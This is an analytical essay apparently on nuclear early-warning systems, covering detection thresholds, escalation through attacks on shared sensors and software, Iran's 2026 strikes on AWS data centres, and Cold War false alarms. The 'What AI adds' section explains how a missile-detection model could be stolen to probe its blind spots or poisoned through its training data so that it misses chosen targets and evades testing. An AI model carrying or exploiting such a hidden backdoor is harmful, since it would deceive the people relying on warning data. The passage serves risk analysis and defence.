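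The exception is probably less alarming than it seems, because a second press guards only against accidental presses. An operator who has misread the data will press twice. The public text also applies the rule to theatre warnings, so an accidental press would not by itself send a strategic warning to the president. But the main control station issues both theatre and strategic warnings, and its crews could have one fewer check when a false report would be hardest to dismiss.

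"Event mistyping" connects the two missions more directly. It includes reporting a theatre missile as a "CEW" event, or the reverse. Hayes expands CEW as combined early warning, and it appears to be the category for strategic launches. Correct typing is critical, according to the instruction, because it "prompts certain actions at the operational and strategic levels". However, a mistake counts as mistyping only if it remains in the final report. A crew could mislabel a missile at first and correct the label later without any error going on the record, although in Blair's timeline the warning teams give their first assessment just four minutes after launch.

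Crews do misidentify types of missile under pressure. On 13 April 2024 Iran launched about 300 missiles and drones at Israel, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*. The American system provided the necessary warning, but an officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Iran to Golden Dome* said it "wasn't good enough": "There was latency in it. There was mistyping." U.S. Space Force's *Space Force and Air Force Leaders Discuss Missile Defense Strategy* attributes very similar remarks about latency to a senior officer named Schiess. Neither account explains what the crews confused. They may have confused only two types of regional missile, which would matter for missile defence but hardly for nuclear warning.

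### From a sensor report to a threat conference

Strategic warning staff deal with ambiguous reports by holding a series of conferences, each involving more senior people. The best public figures on this process are from the Cold War, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Duty officers at the command posts first hold a missile display conference. If the threat still looks possible, a threat assessment conference brings in people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and starts preparations to protect the forces. The president joins only at the last stage, the missile attack conference.

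| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, to evaluate a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Over these eighteen months, duty officers evaluated 147 possible threats, and only four threat assessment conferences took place. Two were responses to the computer-related false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The other two began with real objects. In October 1979, a coastal radar picked up a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a launch and impact. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told the president's national security adviser that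 launches from there were not unusual. But the "fan" of one missile, the area where it might come down, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

According to figures Hayes cites, routine conferences more than doubled and evaluations of possible threats increased fourfold between the late 1970s and the early 1980s, but only six events in the whole period led to a threat assessment conference. More sensitive sensors or more Soviet tests could each have produced the increase, so it does not mean that the system was getting worse. If anything, the figures suggest that duty officers were good at dismissing ambiguous reports. Nobody outside the government can check whether they still are, because no comparable figures are public today.

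### The trade-off in numbers

Hart and Goldwater called it "a continuing problem" to make the system sensitive enough to catch every launch without flooding it with irrelevant reports. A simple model from signal detection theory, the statistics of picking signals out of noise, shows why the problem persists. The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real warning system.

Suppose that a detector gives each hot object a score, which is higher the more the object resembles a missile. The scores of harmless objects form a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of real launches form a bell curve of the same width with an average of 5, so the two averages are five standard deviations apart. The system reports every object that scores above a threshold *t*. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, then:

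- share of harmless objects reported = 1 − Φ(*t*)
- share of launches reported = 1 − Φ(*t* − 5)

Raising *t* reduces both shares.

| Harmless objects reported | Threshold *t* | False reports per 100,000 harmless objects | Launches caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 100 | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 10 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 | 1 | 77% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 0.1 | 60% |

At the monthly rate Sodders reported, 100,000 potential missile events would take about fifteen months to accumulate. The loosest threshold in the table would produce a false report every four or five days, and the strictest about one every thirteen years. A regional commander could tolerate a false report every few days but not missing 40 missiles out of 100. False reports that often would be unacceptable in a warning that goes to the president.

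Reporting sooner makes the trade-off worse, because the detector has fewer images to average. If the noise in each image is independent, the separation between the curves grows with the square root of the number of images. If the separation of five standard deviations is based on a full set of images, it falls to about 3.5 for a theatre crew that reports after only half of them. To keep catching 97% of launches, the crew would have to accept about 5,000 false reports per 100,000 harmless objects instead of 100.

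A strict threshold is more useful against a large attack than the table suggests. If an attack has ten missiles and the detector has an independent 40% chance of missing each one, it will miss all ten in only about one in 10,000 such attacks. The risk of missing the whole attack is greatest for a single missile or a small salvo.

A second sensor is a better solution than a very strict threshold. If a radar checked every satellite report, had the same error rates as the satellite at the loosest threshold, and made errors independently of it, the two would both report the same harmless object only once in a million times. They would both detect 94% of launches. This matches the false alarm rate of the strictest threshold, with far fewer missed launches. However, the radar report would come at least ten minutes after launch in Blair's sequence, and the errors may not be independent if the satellites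 and the radar share software.

### What AI would change

The conflict between the two standards is older than machine learning. The Cold War satellite system compared each hot object with a library of previously observed Soviet missile signatures, and engineers could update that library by adding an entry. An AI model learns from examples, and training it on new ones can change how it scores every object, including those nobody meant to affect. If both missions relied on one such model, problems could arise in several ways.

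The training itself could cause problems. Engineers train a model by penalising its mistakes on past examples. For a regional commander, they would sensibly penalise missed launches heavily and false reports lightly, so the model would tend to classify doubtful objects as missiles. A strategic user could offset this general tendency by raising the threshold, but gaps in what the model had learned would be harder to correct. Regional launches would dominate the training data, so the model might become very good at telling one short-range missile from another while learning little about intercontinental ones. If intercontinental launches scored half a standard deviation lower in the illustration, the model would catch 40% of them at the strictest threshold instead of 60%. Theatre users' own results would not change, so they would have no reason to report a problem.

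Confidence scores can also mislead when people reuse them for another purpose. Suppose that during a regional war half of the objects a model scores are real missiles, and that 99 out of 100 objects with a score of 99% are real. The evidence behind such a score favours a launch by 99 to 1. In quieter traffic, with Sodders's 1,200 false alarms for every real event, an object with the same evidence would be real only about 8% of the time. Unless someone recalibrated the model, the screen would still show 99%. An officer might also confuse this figure with the "high confidence" that warning teams report before the call to the president.

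No one knows the right starting odds for a nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. Whoever builds the Defense Innovation Unit's threat software will have to decide which traffic to calibrate its confidence scores for.

War also brings missile traffic that may be absent from a model's training data. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, the site of the main control station, compared with the hundreds that may fly in a single day of war. The BBC's *'Sparring in space'* describes the same operations room handling Iran's 2025 missile attack on the American base at al-Udeid in Qatar. In a large salvo, plumes overlap, interceptors climb to meet the missiles, and debris falls from both. A model trained on quiet shifts might give high confidence scores to objects unlike any it was trained on. Staff would have little time to question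 those scores. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026) describes timelines on the operations floor shrinking from minutes to seconds after an alert.

Human crews had to adapt too. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Even Better’*, a sergeant says the unit built new training using data from Iran's April 2024 attack, which "really showed how they operate". The equivalent for an AI model would be retraining on Iranian salvos. That should help against the next one, but it might not help the model recognise a lone missile from a submarine, and could make it worse at doing so.

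### Updates for one user

The two missions also need updates at different speeds. Strategic Command's 2004 directive called for new missile profiles to reach theatre users quickly because the threat was constantly changing. The 11th Space Warning Squadron, which tests new tools for infrared data, sometimes delivers them to regional commanders "within days", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Unit that Tracked Iranian Missiles Earns New Honor*. The squadron's awards package credits its work with increasing on-time warning by 69%. Under SI 534-16, by contrast, review boards strictly control the warning system's design and operating procedures. If both missions shared one model, either regional forces would have to wait for the boards, or strategic warning would change faster than the boards could examine it.

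A small update made for theatre users could greatly increase false alarms for strategic users. Suppose the update raises every score in the illustration by half a standard deviation. At the loosest threshold, the model catches 99% of launches instead of 97%, and false reports rise from 100 to about 480 per 100,000 harmless objects. A commander under fire might well accept that. But if strategic users keep the strictest threshold, their false reports increase tenfold, from one about every thirteen years to one about every fifteen months. They would also catch more launches, 77% instead of 60%, but nobody would have decided that this was worth the extra false alarms.

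Testing would not easily reveal the change. To be 95% sure that a model falsely reports no more than one in 1,000 harmless objects, testers need to run it on about 3,000 of them without a false report. At Sodders's rate, they could collect these in two weeks. To confirm a rate of one in a million, they would need about three million, which would take 38 years. Testers can speed this up by replaying recordings or running simulations, but recordings contain only past traffic, and simulations include only what their designers thought of. A theatre user could therefore know within weeks whether an update met the theatre standard, while a strategic user would have to rely much more on assumptions.

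### Where better discrimination helps

AI could also considerably ease the conflict between the two standards. If a better model increased the separation in the illustration from five standard deviations to about 6.7, the strictest threshold would catch 97% of launches, as many as the loosest one did before. Both users would gain without having to compromise. The false-track filter that Sodders described is a modest real example.

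Sharing data can also help. A strategic model trained without launches from regional wars might have too few examples to learn what missiles look like in bad weather, in daylight or in large numbers. The two missions can share a model and still use separate thresholds, provided that someone sets and tests each threshold for its own mission.

Hayes is more pessimistic. He calls designing procedures around unambiguous information "often misleading if not delusional", since real events seldom provide it. He also argues that the loosely connected regional commands of the 1980s could contain an error, whereas today's centralised system might amplify it within minutes. His first criticism is persuasive about the satellites, and Space Operations Command largely concedes this by requiring a second source. The second is plausible but harder to assess, because Hayes infers it from the procedures and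 cites no case in which a theatre error set off a strategic alert.

How much AI helps will depend on how armed forces use a better detector. They could reduce false reports, or they could issue warnings sooner, based on fewer images, with as many false reports as before. Theatre commanders have good reason to prefer earlier warnings. Even a detector that never mistook glare for a missile would leave some ambiguity. It would still have reported the Soviet launches of March 1980, and officers would still have had to work out where one of the missiles was going.

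## Attacks aimed at conventional operations that damage nuclear warning

Acton describes three ways an incidental attack, which weakens nuclear command only as a side effect, could push a conventional war towards nuclear use.

| Mechanism | What the attacker intends | What the target sees | What the target may infer | Whom it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted warning | To get conventional missiles past regional defences | Warning satellites or radars fail in the middle of a war | The enemy is preparing a nuclear strike | United States |
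| Crisis instability | To protect its own satellites or disrupt conventional forces | Radars or communication links fail | The enemy is about to attack its nuclear forces | Russia, China |
| Damage-limitation window | To weaken conventional operations | It is losing the sensors it needs to find enemy missiles and guide defences | If the war turns nuclear later, it will be too late to limit the damage | United States |

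### What each side fears

In Acton's example of misinterpreted warning, American defences in Europe are shooting down Russian conventional missiles, so Moscow attacks the early-warning system that supports those defences. Washington could reasonably but mistakenly conclude that Moscow was preparing for limited nuclear strikes on the United States, because the defences of the American homeland need the same warning data. In the 2017 Carnegie volume edited by Acton, the Russian contributors wrote that a limited strategic strike, whether nuclear or conventional, might require the attacker to disable warning satellites first. An attack on the warning system could therefore be preparation for such a strike or an attempt to help conventional missiles get through in Europe.

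How alarmed Washington should be depends partly on how well officials understand the conventional motive. Suppose, for illustration, that they start with a 1% estimate that Russia is preparing a limited nuclear strike, and are sure that such preparations would include an attack on the satellites. If they think a Russia fighting only a conventional war would attack the satellites 10% of the time, the attack should raise their estimate to about 9%. If they think it would do so half the time, their estimate should rise only to about 2%, though that is still double where they started. This supports Acton's view that simply making officials aware of the conventional reasons for such attacks could prevent some provocative responses.

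American policy has encouraged the more alarming interpretation. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration threatened to consider using nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command systems. In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2018), Acton called nuclear use in such a case disproportionate, because attacks on satellites would almost certainly kill nobody, while a nuclear war might kill tens or hundreds of millions. Acton considered a milder response more likely. The United States might threaten nuclear use if the attacks continued, and then feel bound to carry out the threat. Or it might bomb anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia or China, which would be especially escalatory if it had not already struck those areas.

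Crisis instability starts from a different fear, that of a disarming attack. Acton and colleagues report that Russia and China worry about such an attack with conventional weapons, partly because a threat to answer it with nuclear weapons might not be credible. They also worry that American defences could intercept any surviving missiles. If the United States destroyed a Russian radar to protect its own satellites, Russia could mistake this for the start of a disarming attack. The United States does not currently have this fear, but it might if its links to its nuclear forces became vulnerable.

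Moscow might respond by dispersing mobile missiles, putting bombers on alert or making nuclear threats. If it lost its warning satellites, it might also begin the sequence for launching intercontinental missiles. According to the Russian contributors, under standard procedures the launch itself would probably wait until ground radars confirmed an attack or the enemy destroyed those radars. The United States also has a reason to destroy the radars in a conventional war. Conventional attacks on the satellites and radars could therefore meet the conditions for both starting the sequence and launching, even if no nuclear missile had been fired.

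China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first makes a Chinese first strike less likely, although foreign officials doubt that the pledge would hold if conventional weapons were hitting Chinese nuclear forces. Even if China kept the pledge, it might move nuclear-armed missiles out of their bases to protect them. American officers could mistake this for preparation to fire them, so crisis instability in China could lead to a misinterpreted warning in the United States. The pressure on China would be greater if it adopted launch under attack.

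The damage-limitation window can lead to escalation even when leaders judge the enemy's intentions correctly. The United States plans to reduce the harm it would suffer in a nuclear war by destroying enemy missiles before launch and intercepting the rest. This would require sensors to locate mobile missiles and guide the interceptors. If China began to destroy those sensors during a conventional war, American leaders might correctly believe that no nuclear attack was coming and still feel that they had to act before they lost the ability to limit the damage. They could feel the same pressure if they only expected an attack on the sensors. Reassurance about intentions would help much less here than with a misinterpreted warning, because the loss of capability would be real.

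In a preface written after publication, Acton said that damage limitation would almost certainly fail against Russia or China, after some readers took this argument to mean that the United States could disarm either country. Leaders might still be reluctant to give it up, not least because they might not understand how unlikely it was to work. Acton developed the idea for the United States, but it should apply to any state with similar plans. Russia is widely thought to have them, and India may be moving toward them.

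### If the target is an AI fusion system

Acton's examples mostly involve satellites and radars. In a hypothetical war in the western Pacific, an attack on shared software could set off all three mechanisms.

In a hypothetical war, China is firing conventional ballistic missiles at American bases. An AI fusion system combines satellite, radar and intelligence data to show interceptor crews which missiles to engage. The same system supplies some of the information that officers in North America use to judge whether the homeland is under attack. Chinese planners do not know about this second use, but they do know that the interceptors are stopping most of their missiles. Destroying satellites would scatter debris and look drastic, so they use malware to shut down the fusion system instead. They expect this to weaken the missile defenses for a few hours.

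Crews in the Pacific and officers in North America both see the fused tracks stop updating, though the satellites and radars still work. If the officers can return to the separate sensor feeds, they can still warn of an attack, with some loss of speed and convenience. But they have only minutes to do so, and after years of relying on the fused picture they may be slow to interpret the raw data. If the old displays no longer exist, a software failure could leave the officers almost as blind as losing the satellites would.

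Suppose officials cannot quickly establish whether any missile is heading for North America. Their information would fit a software fault, a conventional attack or preparation for a limited nuclear strike. If their superiors most fear preparation for a nuclear strike, the result is a misinterpreted warning. Other officials may guess that the attack was aimed at conventional operations, but still believe the damage-limitation window is closing because the fusion system also helped to track China's mobile nuclear missiles.

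To protect the systems it has left, Washington bombs anti-satellite weapons and a cyber unit's headquarters deep inside China, where it had not attacked before. Beijing sees the strikes coming closer to its nuclear forces and disperses its nuclear-armed missiles to keep them safe, which is an example of crisis instability. The fusion system is still down, so the Americans must interpret this movement with less information than usual.

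Each government has taken several steps it considers defensive, but nuclear war is still not inevitable. Officers might confirm from the raw feeds that no attack is coming, engineers might restore the software, or leaders might wait. Russia, for example, has not responded to Ukrainian strikes on its strategic assets with nuclear weapons.

Attacking software rather than hardware has mixed effects on the risk of escalation. The owner can often restore the software, so it is under less pressure to act before the loss becomes permanent. But a failed program leaves fewer clues about the cause than a shattered satellite does, so the owner may not know at first whether anyone attacked it. The attacker may also be more willing to target software because it believes the damage will be temporary and contained.

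### Three routes through computer networks

A cyber operation could create a false impression of attack even if its target had only a nuclear role. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) identifies three ways a relatively harmless intrusion might do so.

A government might mistake espionage for sabotage. Nuclear-armed states have a strong defensive reason to watch each other's forces for signs of an impending launch. Spying through computer networks could help, because no practical number of high-resolution satellites in low orbit could watch one place continuously. But defenders who find an intruder may take a long time to work out what the malware can do. Even if they prove that it only copies data, someone could still use the same entry point to send something destructive until the defenders find and close it.

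Catching a spy inside its command network would also alarm a state because it would show that at least some of its defences had failed, whereas a state that hides its missiles from satellites generally does not know whether the camouflage has worked. The state that caught the spy might fear that the stolen information would guide an attack. Russia or China might conclude that Washington was preparing to disable their nuclear forces. The United States, which is more confident that its forces would survive, would be more likely to suspect a coming nuclear strike.

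Malware could also spread by accident if an attacker aimed it only at a conventional network but misunderstood how that network connects to others. Planners can estimate how far a physical weapon might miss its target, but they have no equally good way to estimate how far malware might spread. Attackers usually tailor malware to one target, and once they reveal it, the victim can repair the weakness it exploits. Attackers therefore have to rely on simulations, whose accuracy is limited by their intelligence about the target.

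Isolating nuclear networks reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. Acton notes that every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can deliver both nuclear and conventional weapons, and these could connect the nuclear and conventional command systems. Shared warning and communication systems probably have direct connections to conventional networks, so malware could reach them more easily.

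The last route involves a third party. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to penetrate American nuclear networks. If the United States discovered a North Korean intrusion during a confrontation with China, it might blame China, much as officials blamed Iraq in 1998 for a hack by teenagers. During the Cold War, some American strategists imagined China firing a nuclear weapon to trick the superpowers into destroying each other. Acton calls that fear absurd, since China would have gained nothing from such a war, but thinks cyber operations make an unintended version plausible. Doubt about who was responsible might restrain the victim, but an intrusion, unlike one stray missile, can look like the start of an all-out attack.

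Experts disagree about how exposed nuclear networks are. According to the Russian chapter, as published by the Carnegie Moscow Center (2017), isolation and heavy protection probably kept strategic command systems safe from cyberattack, but the radio links that control warning satellites were more vulnerable, and an intruder could use them to create a false alarm. Acton cites another prominent Russian scholar, Sergey Rogov, who called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats because they might paralyse the whole command system. Chinese analysts also worry about cyber infiltration. Such fears could affect crisis instability more than how secure the networks actually are.

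### What AI adds

There is no publicly known case of an intruder stealing or tampering with an AI model that warns of nuclear attack. But the way engineers build and distribute models gives some idea of how AI could affect each of these routes.

AI makes it harder to separate espionage from sabotage. Stealing a model and altering it both begin with entering the network, obtaining an administrator's privileges and finding the files, so defenders who discover an intruder at this stage cannot tell which was intended. Theft can also prepare for sabotage, because a rival with a private copy of a missile-detection model could test millions of flight paths, decoys and patterns of interference to learn which ones cause it to miss a missile. Acton's point that attackers cannot properly test their cyber weapons would not apply to this part of the attack. If the owner used the same model for regional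 defence and strategic warning, a theft aimed at regional defence would also expose weaknesses in strategic warning.

Tampering may also stay hidden for a long time. Acton notes that a well-designed cyber weapon can make a loss of data look like a malfunction, or feed false information to decision-makers. The Stuxnet virus, reportedly created by the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges while showing their operators reassuring readings. An attacker could do something similar to an AI system through data poisoning, which means planting misleading examples in a model's training data. The model then makes errors in the circumstances the attacker has chosen and behaves normally the rest of the time.

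Ordinary testing might miss this. Suppose testers replay 6,000 recorded launches, about as many as Space Command tracked in 2025, to a model that normally detects 97% of them. They should expect about 180 misses. If an attacker has made the model miss one rare type of missile, and six of the recordings show that type, the expected number rises to about 186. Chance alone often changes the total by a dozen or more. Testers who checked each type separately would notice that the model missed all six. But an attacker could make the error depend on something less obvious, such as a particular pattern of decoys, and the recordings might contain no example of it.

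Poisoned data could enter a military model if an intruder altered the archive of past launches, or if an ally unknowingly passed on records that someone had corrupted. The Defense Innovation Unit's plan to train its threat software on records of how staff use it would create another entry point. None of these routes is easy, and an attacker would need to know a lot about the training process to produce a precise error. A clumsy attempt might only make the model worse, but that would still matter if the owner relied on it.

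Discovering poisoned data during a war could do as much damage as the data itself. The model's owner would not know what else the attacker had changed, or whether the attacker meant to help conventional missiles get through or to hide a nuclear strike. The cautious course would be to stop using the model everywhere, but commanders could then lose their view of both the regional and the strategic situation at once. The attacker might also have planted the data years earlier, perhaps for use in a different conflict, which would make it even harder to tell who did it and why.

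Shared AI models also give saboteurs a new way to reach nuclear networks. Malware spreads through a connection between networks or an infected device that someone carries across, but staff may install a corrupted model on each network themselves as an approved update, even on networks cut off from the outside. An attacker who altered a model to weaken air defence in one region could therefore affect nuclear warning without knowing that both used the same model. Once the owner found the same alteration on both networks, it would find it hard to believe that the effect on nuclear warning was an accident.

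### James Johnson's broader account

Acton starts with particular systems and asks how their owner would react to losing them. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) focuses more on how AI changes the way rivals see each other. Johnson, a political scientist, takes up the three causes of inadvertent escalation that Posen identified in 1991: the security dilemma, the fog of war and offensive military doctrine.

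A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. AI could improve conventional weapons and help them find mobile missile launchers or submarines. A rival could see these abilities as a threat to its nuclear forces, even if their owner wanted them only for conventional war. This would make incidental attacks more frightening. For example, losing a radar would alarm China more if it believed that American AI could then find and destroy its hidden missiles, even if that belief were wrong. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often based on outdated or inaccurate projections.

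Johnson also discusses the capability/vulnerability paradox, the idea that relying on a powerful new resource can give both sides a reason to strike first. The enemy wants to destroy the resource, and the owner wants to use it before that happens. This applies well to a shared AI system, because the more tasks it performs, the more an enemy gains by disabling it and the more the owner loses by waiting. The argument resembles Acton's damage-limitation window but covers conventional operations too.

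Johnson uses "the fog of war" to mean the confusion of conflict, which AI could worsen by flooding officials with information and making disinformation easier to produce. Outsiders could exploit this without entering any military network. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* describes a false news report in 2016 that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry then pointed out that the report was fictitious. The exchange had no serious consequences and did not require AI, but it supports the idea that a third party can start a quarrel between nuclear powers. Johnson concedes that the effect of newer disinformation techniques in a nuclear crisis is still untested.

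Johnson and Acton largely agree on doctrine. In a war between the United States and China, Johnson sees danger in American plans to attack command systems, China's mixing of nuclear and conventional missiles, and both countries' preference for using cyber weapons early. Johnson's earlier article, *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, adds that states with vulnerable arsenals, such as North Korea and perhaps China, may be more inclined to automate their nuclear forces, though it does not report that either country has done so. If they did, the states most likely to fear a disarming strike might also have the fewest people in a position to question a false alarm.

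Johnson's account covers more ground than Acton's, but it is less precise about how one event leads to the next. Johnson names many pressures that could make escalation worse without showing how strong any of them would be. Johnson also sees possible benefits in AI, which could find weaknesses in the cyber defences of command systems before an enemy did. Better early warning might also help China distinguish conventional from nuclear weapons in an incoming attack, which would reduce crisis instability. Johnson does not work through whether it would still do so after an attack on the AI itself.

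### Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres

In 2026 Iran became the first country known to have deliberately attacked commercial data centres from the air during a war. Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. A drone that landed near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it, according to Amazon's statement in Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The strikes disrupted banking, payments and delivery services in the region.

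AWS also hosts military AI. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the American armed forces use AWS to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence work. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* specifies that they use the unclassified version of Claude. Several news organisations reported that American forces used Claude to assess intelligence and identify targets in the same war. But nobody has shown that the three damaged sites were running Claude or any other military AI. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claims about the Bahrain site, and the American armed forces did not disclose whether the strikes affected their operations.

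Iran's Fars news agency said that the attack on the Bahrain site was deliberate and was meant to reveal how such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. But Amazon said that a drone had landed nearby, and according to an analysis carried by Georgia Tech, it is unclear whether Iran aimed at the site at all. The case for a deliberate attack is stronger in the Emirates, where two sites took direct hits.

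*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, suggests that Iran may have wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, disrupt daily life, and either damage or learn about its enemies' military computing. RUSI's analysts think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites held American or Israeli military work. Cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers or say where they store each customer's data, and they can move work between sites. After the strikes, AWS advised customers to move their work out of the conflict area.

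This is the best real evidence for one part of the scenario, that an attacker may not know what else a target supports. The owner may know little more, since RUSI finds that most governments lack a detailed record of which critical services depend on which data centres. According to Kahn, the Pentagon's joint all-domain networks run on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps. The Pentagon also wants to integrate nuclear command with those networks, though no public source reports that nuclear warning data is held in a commercial cloud. RUSI also reports that AWS hosts the Maven Smart System, which Space Command has been testing. If computing work moves between sites during a war, even an attacker with good intelligence could hit something it had meant to avoid.

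The strikes are much weaker evidence about what happens after such an attack. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so Washington had no reason to see the damage as preparation for a nuclear strike. The same attack would have been harder to interpret if it had come from Russia.

Attacks on data centres continued. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* reports that American or Israeli forces hit a data centre in Tehran in March, and that on 31 March Iranian state media threatened a list of American companies including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Palantir. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who points out that an attacker can take a data centre offline by destroying some of its cooling equipment, without touching the computers. A modest strike could therefore stop every service in the building, including those the attacker did not mean to disrupt.

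The law of war offers only partial protection. According to RUSI, a state may lawfully attack a data centre that does both military and civilian work if the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians. A commander applying that test would have to consider hospitals and banks that depended on the site, but the test would not reveal a nuclear warning system whose presence there was secret.

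## Failures without an attacker

A warning system can show signs of an attack when nobody has attacked. A fault may make missiles appear on a screen when none are in the air, or it may cut off the sensors, as an enemy might do just before striking. Five American cases are well documented, two of false data and three of lost contact. In each, a single cause affected several channels at once.

| Date | What the channels shared | What staff saw | How long it lasted | What forces did | What exposed the error |
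|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1961 | One point where all the lines met | Signs of trouble at the warning radars, then dead phone lines | Just over 4 minutes | Half the bomber force moved to the runways | The lines came back |
| May 1967 | Exposure to the same solar storm | Interference on the warning radars | Staff had under 30 minutes to explain it | More bombers prepared to launch | Space-weather forecasters identified the cause |
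| November 1979 | NORAD's main computer system | Over 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way | 6 to 8 minutes | Ten fighters and the president's command aircraft took off | Satellites and radars showed nothing |
| June 1980 | A minicomputer that prepared messages | 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020 | About half an hour | Bomber crews started their engines | Satellites and radars showed nothing, and the numbers made no sense |
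| October 2010 | A communications network | No contact with 50 nuclear missiles | About 45 minutes | Guards inspected every silo | Crews traced the fault to one control centre |

### False data

Sensors can produce false data, as Soviet satellites did in 1983 when they reported sunlight as missiles. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 began in the computers. In 1995, Russian radars correctly tracked a Norwegian research rocket, and the danger came from how officers interpreted it.

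On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing new software with a simulated world war. According to U.S. Space Force, the simulation was meant to run on an off-line backup system. Some of it reached the live warning display, and the computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Declassified files in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) suggest that the cause was less clear than newspapers implied when they reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD could not reproduce the fault, and its commander was unsure whether to blame a person, the computer or both.

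NORAD's staff did not immediately recognise the attack as false, which is unsurprising, since a test scenario is supposed to resemble a real attack. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded Defence Secretary Harold Brown's explanation of how officials realised the error. The Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, received some data straight from the sensors. In less than a minute, officials at both noticed signs that did not fit a real mass attack, and NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies at about the same time. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had picked up none of the 200 submarine-launched missiles on the screen.

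Brown told President Carter that officers took less than six minutes to establish that the attack was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes and says the test data were live for three of them. By then ten fighters had taken off, along with the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though without the president. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces also reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and no nuclear forces went on higher alert. He had an interest in reassuring the president, but his memo was secret and written in the same month as the false alarm, so it is probably the better evidence.

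Before the incident, NORAD had seen the risk of testing on a live system and asked for a separate test computer, but the Pentagon refused for lack of funds. After the incident, the Air Force built a $16 million test centre away from the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

The alarms of 1980 came instead from a faulty chip in the minicomputer that prepared NORAD's filler messages. NORAD constantly sent these messages to the other command posts so they could tell the lines were working. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In the early hours of 3 June, the chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Hart and Goldwater found that it did so at random, so each command post received different numbers.

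The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives the timings. SAC's display showed two missiles, then 200. In less than two minutes, SAC had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Six minutes after the first false display, the number of missiles displayed rose to 2,020. At twelve minutes, the Pentagon's display began to show 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly landed. Officers convened a threat assessment conference, which prompted the American command in the Pacific to launch its airborne command post. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC's alert ended a minute later.

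NORAD could not see any of this on its own screen, because its display received the data by another route. It also had no way of knowing what it was sending to the other command posts. But officers at those posts had good reasons to doubt the numbers. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the count jumped around in a way that it would not in a real attack, and the posts disagreed about what was coming. Hart and Goldwater report that all of the posts rejected the numbers within minutes.

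Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The error reappeared, and SAC's crews had to start their engines again. Engineers had installed a program after the first incident to recognise a repeat, but it did not stop the second. Brown told Carter in July that the suspect chip, which cost 46 cents, had not failed again in tests.

Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both descriptions seem fair. Every step the forces took was easy to reverse, but they took the first ones before anyone had established what was happening. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack during the confusion. Brown similarly worried that repeated false alarms might cause people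 to ignore a real one.

In 1985 GAO found that NORAD's computers were still reporting false events after the repairs. It also found that engineers had difficulty changing the software because the system did not separate its functions, an early example of the maintenance problems that shared systems can cause.

### Silence

In late 1961, during the Berlin crisis, SAC lost contact with the radars that watched for missiles coming over the Arctic. At about 5 a.m., lights on a board at SAC headquarters in Nebraska showed that something was wrong with the radars. Officers knew that an enemy would have good reason to destroy the radars first. When they tried to call the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs, those lines were dead too. Fryklund reported the story in the Washington Star a few months later (*4-Minute Nightmare*, 1962).

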